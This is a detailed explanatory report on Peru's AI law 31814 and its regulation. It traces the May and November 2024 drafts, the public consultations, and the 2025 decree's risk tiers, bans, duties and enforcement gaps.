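# Peru's 2024 draft AI regulations and the public consultations on them

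## What did Peru's AI law leave to a regulation, and how was the public consulted?

In 2024 Peru's government twice published draft rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and invited the public to comment. The rules implement Law 31814, a short statute of July 2023 that promotes the use of AI for economic and social development and leaves almost all the detail to a regulation. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (the Secretariat), an office within the prime minister's department, was responsible for both drafts and published them on 2 May 2024 (the May draft) and 19 November 2024 (the November draft). The government approved a further revision in September 2025 as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM (the 2025 regulation).

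Anaís Zavala Huayzara, a regulation specialist at the Secretariat, told Congress's science committee on 28 April 2025 how the second draft came about (transcript in Congreso de la República, *16.ª sesión ordinaria*, 2025). The Secretariat received about a thousand contributions on the May draft and used them to write a new one. It then asked the Multisectoral Commission for Regulatory Quality (the Commission), a government body that reviews proposed rules, to exempt the new draft from regulatory impact analysis, which is a study of the problem a rule addresses, the alternatives to the rule and its likely costs and benefits. The Commission refused because the draft covered private organisations as well as public ones. After the refusal, the Secretariat published the draft and opened a second round of comments.

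### What the law contains and what it leaves open

The Congreso de la República's *Ley 31814* (2023) has a preliminary title with six principles, followed by five articles and one closing provision. The first principle, a single sentence, promotes a risk-based approach to using and developing AI but does not define or rank risks. The others concern internet governance, the digital society, ethical development, privacy and wide participation in the debate on AI policy. Only the privacy principle is written as a prohibition, under which AI must not violate people's privacy. The participation principle is relevant to the consultations because it promotes debate among individuals, companies and public institutions over how Peru should regulate AI.

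Article 3 defines AI, AI-based systems, algorithms and emerging technologies. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology with the potential to improve well-being and raise productivity, which is close to an endorsement and would not help a company work out whether the law covers its product. It defines an AI-based system more usefully, as an electronic-mechanical system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, with varying degrees of autonomy. Both definitions follow the wording of a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Peru is seeking to join.

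Article 4 makes the Secretariat the national authority on AI, responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising its use and promotion. Almost all the actions it lists are promotional: adoption of AI, training for professionals, digital infrastructure, good public data, ethical guidelines, and collaboration at home and abroad. Article 5 requires the Secretariat to report to Congress every year, and to report immediately to Congress's intelligence committee if it identifies grave threats to national cybersecurity.

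The law has no risk categories, list of banned uses, or penalties, and it places no specific duties on people who build or use AI systems. Its closing provision gave the executive ninety working days to approve a regulation.

The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), which approved the final text, cites article 118(8) of Peru's Constitution as part of its legal basis. That clause lets the President issue regulations to carry out laws, provided they neither breach nor distort those laws. A regulation can therefore fill these gaps by defining terms, setting procedures and working out what a principle requires in practice, but it cannot contradict the statute.

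Penalties face a stricter limit because, under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, Law 27444, only a norm with the rank of a law can give an agency the power to punish and set the penalties. The Secretariat could write a ban into the regulation but could not create a fine for breaking it. Under the 2025 regulation, it refers suspected breaches to other authorities. A later bill in the Congreso de la República would add an article to Law 31814 making breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under each sector's existing rules.

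It was less clear that the regulation could cover private companies, because Law 31814 does not specify whom it covers, as Zavala conceded to the committee. The Secretariat answered that the law centres on the human being, and that the state cannot protect human rights by imposing obligations on only one sector. Access Now and Hiperderecho (2024), two digital-rights organisations, had argued similarly in their comments on the May draft. They pointed to the 2020 emergency decree on digital transformation, which extends the rules in that field to companies "where applicable", and saw no reason to exempt private firms from duties that public bodies would bear. The argument is reasonable, though it relies more on the law's purpose and a related decree than on any article of Law 31814. The wider scope also meant that the Secretariat lost its exemption from impact analysis.

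### Regulation by risk

Regulation by risk means that the duties on an AI system grow with the harm it could do. Legislators sort uses of AI into tiers. They ban a small top tier, allow a second tier under conditions such as human oversight and record-keeping, and leave most of the rest alone. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law of this kind, and Observatorio Legislativo CELE, a legislative monitor run by a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, notes its reputation as the most comprehensive framework so far. The Act was also Peru's main model. León Pacheco (2025), in *IA en el Perú*, a report for Hiperderecho, finds that the 2025 regulation follows the European approach and that the government's explanatory memorandum also compares Korea, China and Canada. Peru's final text has three tiers (prohibited, high-risk and acceptable uses), while the EU also has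 a separate set of transparency duties for systems such as chatbots. When the May draft came out, the European text was politically settled but still awaited the EU Council's final approval, given on 21 May 2024.

### The timetable

The period of 90 working days from the law's entry into force ended in November 2023. The May 2024 draft appeared more than five months after the period ended, and the approved regulation almost two years after it ended.

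| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | The official gazette, *El Peruano*, publishes Law 31814 |
| November 2023 | The law's deadline for a regulation passes |
| 2 May 2024 | The government publishes the May draft and invites comments |
| 1 June 2024 | The first comment period closes |
| 19 November 2024 | The Secretariat publishes the November draft |
| 25 November 2024 | The second comment period opens |
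| 6 December 2024 | The second comment period closes |
| April 2025 | The Secretariat sends a revised text to the Commission |
| 9 September 2025 | *El Peruano* publishes the 2025 regulation |
| 22 January 2026 | The 2025 regulation enters into force |

The last date comes from the law firm Osterling, in *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, and follows from a clause in the decree that delayed most of the text from taking effect for ninety working days. A few closing provisions, including one that orders a national AI strategy, took effect the day after publication. Many of the duties start after those ninety days, on a schedule that runs up to four years from publication.

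### The first consultation: May 2024

For the first round of consultation, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Resolución Ministerial N° 132-2024-PCM* (2024) ordered the publication of three documents on the department's website: the draft regulation, the draft supreme decree that would approve it, and an explanatory memorandum. As its legal basis, the resolution cites 2022 rules that require ministries to publish every draft regulation of this type for public comment. It also cites 2009 rules under which public bodies must normally publish a draft at least thirty days before it is due to take effect and let interested people comment.

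Anyone could respond, including public bodies, companies and individual citizens, by writing to a single official email address. The consultation lasted thirty calendar days from the day after publication, so it strictly ran from 3 May to 1 June, though chronologies such as Digital Policy Alert's *Peru* start it on 2 May, the day the draft appeared. Some public bodies used nearly all of that time. For example, *Comentarios al proyecto de reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, which Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024) drafted for the telecoms regulator, is dated 31 May.

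The resolution made the Secretariat responsible for receiving, processing and systematising the comments, but did not require it to answer or publish them.

### The second consultation: November and December 2024

For the second round, the Secretariat replaced email with an online form on Facilita Perú, the state's platform for digital requests, and, by Zavala's account, also held consultations in person. The recitals (background paragraphs) of the approving decree, which is the official record, state that the consultation ran from 25 November to 6 December, and Digital Policy Alert's chronology agrees. Some accounts say it began on 19 November, which is when the Secretariat published the draft according to both Digital Policy Alert and ailegaltech's *Nuevo proyecto de reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, but 25 November is the better-supported opening date.

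The May resolution listed each document the government was to publish, but the public record of the November release mentions only the draft regulation. It is unclear whether a new explanatory memorandum came with it.

By the decree's dates, the second comment period lasted 12 calendar days (10 weekdays), compared with 30 (21 weekdays) for the first. A careful reader could have started on 19 November, six days before the form opened, but would still have had only 18 days to study the rewritten text, compare it with the May draft and agree on a response. That is tight for a company with a legal department, and a small association that needs its members' approval may not have time to take part at all.

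Despite the short window, the second round drew more than 2,300 contributions, over twice as many as the first, according to Zavala. They came from civil society, experts, universities, public bodies and companies. The rise does not show that 12 days were enough, because an online form is easier to use than an email address and more people knew after May that a regulation was coming. Zavala also did not define *aportes* (contributions). If the Secretariat counted each remark on each article separately, a few long submissions could account for hundreds of contributions, so neither total can be read as a number of participants.

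### How the Secretariat processed the comments

Zavala told the committee that work on the second round lasted until about March 2025 and required both lawyers and engineers. The Secretariat accepted more than 60% of the contributions in full or in part, or at least 1,380 if the total was 2,300. Zavala said this substantially changed the draft.

That figure is hard to interpret because "in part" can cover anything from a rewritten article to a changed word, and a percentage of contributions doesn't reflect their importance. The Secretariat could accept a hundred terminology corrections and reject the one request that mattered most to the people affected. If the text changed as much as Zavala indicated, the version that went to the Commission in April 2025 also differed substantially from the one people had commented on. The decree's recitals mention no third consultation before the government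 approved the later text.

Zavala expected the Commission to reply in about ten working days. A committee of deputy ministers would then consider the text, and the Secretariat hoped for approval in June. The committee hearing Zavala's presentation had no questions when the chair invited them. *El Peruano* published the regulation on 9 September.

### The regulatory impact file

Because an exemption was refused, the Secretariat had to prepare an impact file and obtain the Commission's approval. According to the decree's recitals, the Commission issued a favourable opinion validating the file. The recitals cite the review procedure in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo N° 023-2025-PCM* (2025). The government introduced those rules on 25 February 2025, after the second consultation had closed and while the Secretariat was still working through the comments.

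Neither the impact file nor the Commission's opinion on it appears to be public, and there is no sign of a table of responses to the comments. Other Peruvian regulations show what such documents look like. For a regulation on passenger transport in small motor vehicles, the Comisión Multisectorial de Calidad Regulatoria (2025) said its review covered the impact analysis, the draft with its explanatory memorandum, and a separate analysis of regulatory quality. The Gobierno del Perú also published a matrix of the comments on that regulation, which lists who made each comment, whether the ministry accepted it and why, and whether it led to a change in the article. The water regulator, SUNASS, treats publishing its answers as the second stage of a consultation.

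With a matrix of that kind for the AI regulation, anyone could check the 60% figure and see whose requests it was based on. The Secretariat must have had something similar to calculate the percentage. León Pacheco describes the same practice with its national survey of the state's digital assets. The Secretariat processed the results and quoted some of them in policy documents, but did not publish the full set. Readers can now trace the consultations' influence on the AI regulation only by comparing the three texts with the comments that organisations chose to publish.

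## What did the May 2024 draft prohibit and require?

The May draft, the Secretariat's *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), is the earliest of those three texts and has 38 articles in five chapters. Much of it covers ways to promote AI, such as training, research funding, public data and a national centre for high-performance computing. Most of the bans and duties are in articles 14 to 26, and nearly all the duties fall on the implementer.

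### Who had to comply

Article 2 covers three groups. The first is the public administration, which includes private entities that provide public services or carry out administrative functions with the state's authorisation, as the law firm Payet, Rey, Cauvi, Pérez Abogados (2024) points out. The second is national, regional and local state-owned companies. The third is civil society organisations, citizens, academia and the private sector, but only "where applicable", the phrase from the 2020 emergency decree. The article does not specify which rules apply to this third group, and it has no exceptions, for instance for the armed forces or for scientific research.

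An implementer is any person or organisation that uses an AI-based system, except exclusively for personal activities. A bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought is an implementer, and so is a shopkeeper who writes advertisements with a chatbot. A company that builds and sells a system without using it is not an implementer.

Access Now and Hiperderecho's *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024) notes that this definition matches the one for deployers in the EU's AI Act. But the Act places most duties about design and training data on providers, the companies that develop systems or have them developed. The May draft places those duties on the implementer too. It mentions providers, distributors and importers in several articles but does not define them.

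The draft defines a foundation model as a model trained on a large volume of data that can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are examples. The term then appears in only one rule, which requires public officials to be careful when they base decisions on such a model's output. The draft places no specific duties on companies that build these models.

### Four risk levels, two of them undefined

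Article 14 sorts AI systems into four levels (unacceptable, high, medium and low) by the risk their use poses to fair treatment, transparency and fundamental rights. Implementers must take measures suited to their system's level.

The draft lists the uses that fall into the top two risk levels, but it gives no criteria or examples for the medium and low levels and attaches no particular duties to either. The Secretariat was to write guidelines on how to assess and classify risk, and had up to a year after publication to approve them. Until then, the difference between medium and low would have had no practical effect, because the draft's general duties apply to implementers at every level. The 2025 regulation has a single residual class, "acceptable risk" (Payet, Rey, Cauvi, Pérez Abogados, *Reglamento de la Ley 31814*, 2025).

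The draft would also have let the Secretariat extend or shorten the lists of high-risk and banned uses by its own resolution, without a new supreme decree. It would have done so after a risk assessment and in coordination with other authorities.

### The three banned uses

Article 15 bans the use of unacceptable-risk systems within Peru. It names three such uses, each with conditions:

- changing a person's behaviour through subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group, when this is likely to cause considerable harm to a person or to the community;
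- rating how trustworthy a person or group is by quantifying their social conduct, when the rating harms them and the social context has nothing to do with the data that went in;
- rating trustworthiness in the same way, when the rating harms them and is unjustified or disproportionate to their conduct.

The last two are forms of social scoring. One involves data from an unrelated context, as when a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score based on the tenant's behaviour on public transport. The other involves disproportionate consequences, as when a city uses a conduct score to exclude a family from its services for a year over one littering offence, even if the data is relevant.

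All three bans depend on harm. A social score that had no detrimental effect on anyone would be lawful under article 15, as would subliminal manipulation that was unlikely to do considerable damage. The bans also cover only use, so a company in Peru could apparently develop a social scoring system and sell it abroad. The draft does not ban facial recognition in public places. It treats all biometric identification as high risk and has no separate rule for real-time identification, which recognises people as a camera records them.

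### The nine high-risk activities

Article 14.2 treats a system as high risk "as a precaution" when someone uses it for any of nine activities.

| Area | Uses that count as high risk |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people from bodily features and sorting them into categories |
| Critical infrastructure | Supporting the security of national assets that provide essential services |
| Education | Deciding admission to educational and vocational training centres, and assessing their students |
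| Work | Selecting, evaluating, hiring and dismissing workers or applicants |
| Social programmes and emergency services | Deciding who gets access, in what order, and when the service ends |
| Credit | Assessing people's creditworthiness |
| Courts | Helping a judicial authority to decide, or to interpret rules or facts |
| Health | Deciding access to care, diagnosis and prognosis with a significant effect on well-being, emergency triage, and evaluating sensitive data such as medical records |
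| Law enforcement | Predicting offences, reoffending or victimisation, assessing emotional states, checking evidence, profiling, and managing prisons |

Most of these entries have no threshold. A program that ranks job applicants and one that only removes duplicate applications could both count as part of "selection", although the second has little influence on who gets the job. Only the health entry mentions a significant impact, and just for some of the uses it covers.

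The law enforcement entry is by far the longest. It allows police and prosecutors to profile people and search large volumes of data for patterns if they meet the duties for high-risk systems.

### Systems whose results nobody can interpret

Under Article 14.2, a system also counts as high risk, whatever its purpose, if it lacks mechanisms for interpreting how it reached a given result.

This matters a great deal for neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical settings, often billions of them, which an automatic training process adjusts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The survey finds that methods for explaining those workings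 have lagged behind what the models can do.

Researchers can break a network's internal activity down into features that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes. The resulting explanations can still be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of these methods, warns that a simplified copy of part of a network may predict that part's output accurately while working differently. It also describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, which can give plausible but incorrect answers.

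If "interpreting" means reliably explaining how the system reached its result, almost every current neural network would be high risk. A travel agency that drafts emails with a chatbot would then have the same ten duties as a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis. The rule would not cover simpler models, such as a short decision tree or a credit formula that adds up points, because people can follow each step.

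Under a looser reading, very few systems would count as high-risk, because the draft requires only mechanisms of interpretation and sets no standard for their accuracy. A vendor could add a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a result and treat the condition as met. The precautionary wording favours the strict reading, but that would classify a lot of everyday software as high-risk, which the Secretariat probably did not intend. The classification guidelines could have settled which reading applies.

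### The ten duties for high-risk systems

Article 16.1 lists ten duties for implementers of high-risk systems, two of which concern risk management. The implementer must identify the risks of the system's intended purpose and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and put suitable measures in place. An independent third party must have evaluated those measures to check that they work and to report the remaining risks. This evaluation is probably the most expensive duty for a small organisation, which would have to pay an outside evaluator.

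Three more duties deal with data and documentation. The implementer must:

- handle training, validation and test data in ways that make them more relevant, representative and complete, and check the sources for bias;
- run a traceability programme for the data and procedures behind the system;
- write reports on how it validated the system in real conditions, in enough detail for someone else to audit and reproduce the work.

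A business that buys a finished product often cannot do the first of these, because the developer chose the training data and may not disclose it.

The system must also keep automatic logs for at least six months from the date of use. The logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference databases, the input data and the person who carried out the operation. These entries suit a face-matching system, which compares an image with a database, better than a hiring tool. The EU's AI Act requires very similar entries only for remote biometric identification.

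The draft requires implementers to instruct users about an AI system's purpose, accuracy, security measures and expected lifespan. They must also provide human control by having someone who can interrupt the system and review and correct its results, with an interface that lets that person understand what it is doing. The person needs training on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

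The remaining two are security and suspension. Security measures must be part of the design and protect against errors, incoherent results and unauthorised use. An implementer can justify its choices by following recognised technical standards. The implementer must stop using the system if it detects a significant risk it cannot manage in any other way.

None of the ten duties is to carry out an impact assessment. The draft mentions only an "ethical impact" approach, which the Secretariat was to include in its ethical guidelines and which private organisations could choose to apply.

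Under Article 16.2, implementers that bought their system from a provider, distributor or importer could show compliance more easily by relying on a certificate. The certificate had to be widely recognised, follow international standards, come from an independent auditor and cover the content of the ten duties. An organisation that built its own system could not use this route. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez also observed that many AI applications had no independent certificate. Even with a good certificate, the buyer would still have to train its own staff and decide when to suspend the system, because a vendor cannot do either for it.

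### Duties that apply at every risk level

Under article 19, implementers must tell citizens or consumers in advance, in clear and simple terms, that they are dealing with an AI system or a product or service with an AI component. The category of products and services with an AI component is very broad and could cover an online shop's product recommendations. When AI contributes to a result that significantly affects a person or company, the affected party can ask for a clear explanation of how the system works and which parameters it used. Implementers must also state who is responsible for the decision, what rights the affected person has and how to exercise them.

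Article 20 adds ethical duties. For example, implementers must have a diverse, multidisciplinary team, follow good practice on reducing bias and respect copyright. The team requirement makes little sense for a self-employed person, who can also be an implementer. Article 25 requires implementers to report digital security incidents to the National Digital Security Centre.

Article 21 makes the implementer liable when the use or development of a system harms fundamental rights. The liability can be civil, administrative or criminal under existing law, so the article does not create a new type of claim. People who believe a system has harmed them can also take legal action against the provider, distributor or importer.

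Article 22 requires every implementer to open a channel where anyone can report misuse of an AI system or a breach of the implementer's duties. Complaints about an implementer would therefore go to the implementer itself. The draft sets no deadline for a reply and leaves the procedure to guidelines. Complaints about personal data go to the National Authority for Personal Data Protection instead.

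Labelling AI-generated content is voluntary under the draft. Under Article 26, the Secretariat encourages providers and implementers to put a visible label on generated or altered text, images, video and audio that people could mistake for authentic material. In a summary published by Global Compliance News, Baker McKenzie's Lima firm lists labelling among the draft's safety measures without mentioning that it is optional.

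### Extra rules for public bodies

The draft would have required public bodies to send the Secretariat a list of the AI systems they used or developed every three months (article 8.2.d), with no equivalent duty for private companies. The list had to include at least each system's type, its intended purpose and the person responsible, and the Secretariat would have published it permanently on the website of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers. Public bodies did not have to list risk levels, so the required details alone would not have shown readers which systems were high risk.

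The draft also requires public bodies to publish the components of the systems they develop for their services, subject to the exceptions in the law on access to public information. Article 30 requires the publication of algorithms, models and processed data from any project with state subsidies or support, which would include private projects. This rule has no exception of its own for trade secrets or personal data. BNamericas' *Spotlight*, a business news summary of the draft, highlights the rule.

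Article 38 provided for a sandbox, a controlled environment for testing new systems under flexible conditions and evaluating their effects. Only public bodies that develop AI could apply to join. The Secretariat would also help them set up other sandboxes.

### Supervision without fines

Article 17 makes the Secretariat responsible for supervising compliance with articles 14 to 16, which contain the risk levels, the bans and the high-risk duties. The transparency and complaint rules fall outside those articles, although article 6 gives the Secretariat the general task of supervising AI adoption. The draft does not explicitly empower it to inspect an organisation, demand documents or order the withdrawal of a system. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez questioned whether the monitoring could extend to private companies.

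The guidelines on supervision, transparency, ethics and complaint channels were due within 180 working days of publication, or roughly eight and a half months, and the classification guidelines were due within a year. The Secretariat could therefore have finished its rules for supervising high-risk systems months before it explained how to identify them. The draft regulation has no transition period for systems already in use.

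The draft also contains no fines or other penalties, so any punishment for using a banned system would have to come from another law. The clearest example is the Personal Data Protection Law, under which the data protection authority can impose sanctions when an AI system misuses personal data. The bill to make breaches of the AI rules themselves punishable, 14544/2025-CR, did not reach committee until 7 May 2026, according to the Congreso de la República's *Informe de Admisibilidad N°20-CCIT-2025-2026* (2026).

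## How did the risk categories and obligations change in the later texts?

The 2025 regulation of the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros bans six uses of AI, while the May draft banned three. It also requires much less of private companies that run high-risk systems. The November draft came between the two, and only its outline is known.

| | May draft | November draft | 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
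| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | Unacceptable and high; no others reported | Prohibited, high, acceptable |
| Banned uses | Manipulation and two forms of social scoring | Unacceptable-risk systems; list not reported | Six uses, with wide exceptions for police work |
| High-risk uses | Nine areas, plus any system whose results nobody can interpret | Not reported | Critical assets, children's education, work, social programmes, credit, health, emotion inference at work and in education, plus a catch-all |
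| Who bears duties | Implementers | Implementers and, for transparency, providers | Developers and implementers |
| Duties on companies | Ten for high-risk systems; disclosure, ethics and complaint channels at every level | Notices on data processing, security by design, labels on AI content | Register, human oversight and transparency for high-risk systems; internal policies and staff training for all |
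| Duties on public bodies | As for companies, plus a quarterly list of systems | High-risk duties as for companies, plus software standards and limits on cloud services | As for companies, plus impact assessments, security audits and open source code |
| Deadlines | Guidelines within 180 working days or a year; no transition period | Not reported | Most duties phased in over one to four years |
| Enforcement | Supervision by the Secretariat, no fines | Supervision by the Secretariat, liability for implementers | Requests for information and referral to other authorities, no fines |

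### What is known of the November draft

Two regulatory trackers summarised the November draft without reproducing its articles. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Secretariat remained the national authority and would promote AI, propose rules, approve guidelines and give technical assistance. The draft repeated the earlier duty to protect privacy throughout a system's life. Providers, as well as the organisations using a system, now had to tell people how it works, which parameters it uses and who is responsible. The tracker's cybersecurity entry also lists backup systems, algorithmic audits and incident reports.

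DataGuidance's *New draft AI regulation opened for comments* (2024) mentions only two risk classes, unacceptable and high. The Secretariat may have already dropped the medium and low levels, or the summary may have left them out because they carried no duties of their own.

The two trackers also differ on labels for AI-generated content, which were voluntary in the May draft. DataGuidance calls them mandatory in the November draft, while Digital Policy Alert records only a provision for visible labelling. Under the 2025 regulation, developers and implementers of high-risk systems may choose a label as one of several ways to inform users. If DataGuidance is right, the Secretariat introduced a labelling duty in November and removed it before approval. But DataGuidance's one-line summary is weak evidence for that, and Baker McKenzie's summary of the May draft had also blurred the distinction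 between voluntary and mandatory labels.

A few changes clearly came after November. The Secretariat replaced the name "unacceptable risk" with "uso indebido" (prohibited use). Digital Policy Alert found an article in the November draft that made implementers liable for violations of fundamental rights, and the Secretariat later removed it. The Secretariat also dropped the limits on public bodies' use of cloud services, and the 2025 regulation instead lets it offer cloud computing to public bodies, researchers, teachers and students.

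Other changes were in place by April 2025, when Anaís Zavala described the revised text to the Congreso de la República. It had a new title on governance and assigned AI tasks to existing officials in public bodies, such as data protection officers. It also encouraged companies to assess the impact of their systems and offered recognition to those that did. Zavala said the aims of the rewrite were promotion, innovation and financing.

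The summaries give no date for the longer list of bans, the narrower high-risk list, the fraud exception or the loss of most of the ten duties. The Secretariat could have made any of these changes in November or in the months after.

### Three risk classes

The 2025 regulation prohibits uses of AI that have an irreversible, significant and negative impact on people's fundamental rights or well-being. High-risk uses, which endanger life, dignity, liberty, physical safety or other fundamental rights, are allowed under conditions. Any use not on the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses in articles 23 and 24 counts as acceptable risk.

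The text does not make clear whether a use on the list of bans must also meet the general definition of a prohibited use, which refers to irreversible impact. If it must, the bans would rarely apply, since a face scan in a public square, for example, seldom does irreversible harm. The better reading seems to be that nobody has to prove irreversible harm, because Article 23 treats a system as prohibited once it is intended for a listed purpose.

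The later texts dropped the May draft's provision allowing the Secretariat to lengthen or shorten the lists by its own resolution. The Secretariat can issue binding opinions on how to interpret the rules, and developers and implementers can ask it to classify a system they are unsure about.

### From three bans to six

Article 23 prohibits AI systems intended to:

- influence people's decisions by deception or manipulation;
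- exercise autonomous lethal capability in civilian settings, without human supervision;
- carry out mass surveillance that has no legal basis or has a disproportionate impact on fundamental rights;
- infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or rate people in ways that produce discriminatory or disproportionate results and violate their rights;
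- identify people biometrically in real time in order to categorise them in public spaces;
- predict that a person will commit a crime, based on a profile or on personality traits.

The ban on manipulation no longer requires that harm be likely. Under the May draft, a betting app that detected when a gambler was losing and then sent tempting offers would have been unlawful only if considerable harm was likely. Under the 2025 regulation, the app is unlawful if it exploits an emotional weakness to change the gambler's behaviour substantially.

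Social scoring no longer has its own entry. The second half of the fourth ban covers both of the May draft's versions of it and applies to any kind of input data, so a regulator would not have to show that a score measured social conduct. But it would have to show a violation of fundamental rights, a stricter test than the detrimental treatment the May draft required.

The biometric ban has two exceptions. One lets a system check a person's digital identity, as when someone unlocks a service with their face. The other covers preliminary investigations of serious crimes: homicide, serious injury, femicide, kidnapping, human trafficking, aggravated robbery, extortion, offences against the public administration, money laundering, drug trafficking, illegal mining, sexual offences and organised crime. Police can also search for missing people in support of such investigations.

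With so many crimes on the list, police in a large city could probably justify using live facial recognition on most days. The EU's AI Act also has exceptions for police, but unlike Peru's article, it generally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand. The wording of Peru's article also leaves a gap, because it prohibits real-time identification "for the categorisation" of people. Comparing passers-by with a list of wanted people identifies them but arguably does not categorise them, so the ban might not cover it.

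The May draft classed crime prediction as a high-risk use but did not ban it. The new ban covers only predictions about people, so software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries is still lawful. It is wider than the EU's ban in one respect, because the EU prohibits these predictions only when they rest *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Article 23.4 also permits systems that help a human assess whether someone took part in an existing crime, if they work from objective, verifiable facts and allow for supervision and audits. That paragraph refers to the biometric ban, although it belongs with the ban on crime prediction. This looks like a drafting error, and it could cause trouble in court.

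### What left the high-risk list

The May draft's rule on uninterpretable systems is gone. A catch-all entry keeps part of the idea by classing a use as high risk if it endangers people's rights or safety and is also either very likely to cause discrimination, stigma or cultural bias, or very hard for humans to supervise. A model is therefore not high risk just because it is hard to explain, and the travel agency's use of a chatbot to draft emails no longer counts as high risk.

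The list of high-risk uses also no longer has an explicit entry for courts. Zavala told the committee about Curia, an AI assistant that the judiciary is introducing to speed up cases and make decisions more predictable. The May draft would have automatically treated a tool that helps judges decide as high risk. Such a tool now counts as high risk only if someone shows that it meets the conditions of the catch-all. The duty of human oversight still mentions justice as a sector, which is odd because no entry on the list covers it.

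Most of the law enforcement entry disappeared along with crime prediction. The high-risk list no longer includes checking evidence, assessing suspects' emotions, managing prisons or biometric identification from recorded footage. A system that police use to match a face from recorded video against a database would have been high-risk under the May draft, but under the 2025 regulation it is high-risk only if the catch-all applies.

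The high-risk list printed in the official gazette skips from letter b to letter e. Two entries may have been dropped late in the drafting, but nothing shows which ones.

Some of the remaining entries changed in scope. The education entry now covers only children and adolescents, so it doesn't apply to a university that screens adult applicants by algorithm. It also exempts systems that support a teacher's assessment without replacing it. The employment entry now also covers setting working conditions. Inferring emotions at work or in education is a new high-risk use, listed at the end of an entry on health, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. The EU bans the same practice, with the same exception.

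### Fewer duties for companies, more for public bodies

The May draft often gave the buyer of a system duties that only its maker could perform. The 2025 regulation corrects this by distinguishing developers from implementers, but it assigns nearly every duty to "the developer or implementer" without dividing the work between them. If a clinic buys diagnostic software, the clinic and the vendor could each claim that the other is responsible for the documentation.

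For a high-risk system, a company must keep an up-to-date register of how the system works, its data sources, the logic of its algorithm and its expected social and ethical effects. The company must tell users in advance what the system is for and what kinds of decisions it can make, while respecting trade secrets. If a decision affects human rights, the people concerned are entitled to an explanation of the main criteria behind it.

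The human oversight requirement is much the same as in May, with a trained person who can stop, correct or overrule the system. It applies to decisions with a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance and access to programmes and basic services. Employment is not on that list, even though hiring and dismissal are high-risk uses. A rejected job applicant would have to rely on the regulation's general principle that humans supervise all AI systems.

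Companies must also adopt internal policies on security, privacy and accountability, and teach their staff about the risks of AI, whatever the risk level. The requirements for outside evaluation, six months of logs and reproducible validation reports are gone, as is the explicit duty to suspend a dangerous system. The general duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is also gone. The transparency article now applies only to high-risk systems, so companies no longer have to tell customers that an ordinary customer-service chatbot is AI.

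Public bodies have more obligations. They must approve an institutional AI policy, follow an international management standard (ISO/IEC 42001) when they develop systems, and publish the source code of publicly funded systems. They must audit a system's security before they introduce it and throughout its operation. For high-risk systems, they must also carry out an impact assessment before development or deployment and correct the problems it finds. The May draft did not require anyone to carry out an impact assessment.

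The assessment is voluntary for companies. The Secretariat promises recognition to firms that do one, but those firms must also record their findings, keep them for at least three years and hand them over if a court or authority demands them. A cautious legal department might therefore conclude that it is safer to skip the assessment.

The later texts also drop the quarterly list of AI systems required of public bodies, which now only have to include AI projects in their digital government plans. The sandbox, which the May draft reserved for public bodies, is open to any developer.

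### A bank's credit-scoring model under both texts

Suppose a private bank buys a model that scores applicants for personal loans. Under the May draft, the bank is the implementer and the model is high risk, whether it is a neural network or a simple points formula. The bank must check the training data for bias, although the vendor may refuse to disclose that data. It must also hire an independent evaluator, log each use, write validation reports and appoint someone who can correct the scores. A suitable certificate from the vendor would make it easier for the bank to prove compliance with many of these duties. A rejected applicant can ask which parameters the model used, complain through the bank's own channel and take legal action against the bank or the vendor.

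Under the 2025 regulation, the credit-scoring model is still high risk. The bank or the vendor keeps the register, and a trained employee must be able to overrule the score. The applicant should be told beforehand that a model is involved, and can expect an explanation of the main factors if the refusal affects human rights. It is debatable whether refusing a consumer loan meets that condition; the May draft required only a significant effect. The May draft also gave companies the right to an explanation. The 2025 regulation gives it to users, whom it defines as natural persons, so a small firm that is refused credit may have no right to one.

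A private bank can skip the impact assessment, but a state-owned bank using the same model cannot, because the timetable places state-owned companies under the public-sector chapter.

The bank might also run a second model that flags suspicious applications. The 2025 regulation exempts AI for detecting financial fraud from the credit entry, as the EU's AI Act does. This makes sense because explaining a fraud filter to applicants would help fraudsters get around it. But an honest applicant whose address matches an earlier fraudster's might lose the loan without the high-risk protections that someone rejected for a low score would have. The exemption depends on how a model is used, so the bank could not avoid its duties by calling the scoring model a fraud detector. The catch-all could also make the fraud model high-risk again if it were very likely to discriminate.

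### Supervision and the timetable

The Secretariat can now demand information from developers and implementers and send them recommendations or technical alerts. It still cannot fine anyone, and the text gives it no power to order a system's withdrawal. It reports to the Comptroller General any officials who neglect their duties, and refers other suspected violations to the competent authority. Complaints no longer go to the implementer. Anyone can report misuse through a government website, and people who believe a system has harmed them can go to the consumer protection agency, the cybercrime police or the data protection authority.

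The bans and risk classes have applied since 22 January 2026, because the phased timetable covers only the transparency article and the chapters on duties. Companies have one year from publication to comply with these provisions for uses in health, education, justice, security, the economy and finance, two for transport, commerce and employment, three for production, agriculture, energy and mining, and four for everything else. Small firms have two years and microenterprises three, whatever their sector. Read literally, these deadlines give a small mining supplier less time than a large mining company, which is probably unintended.

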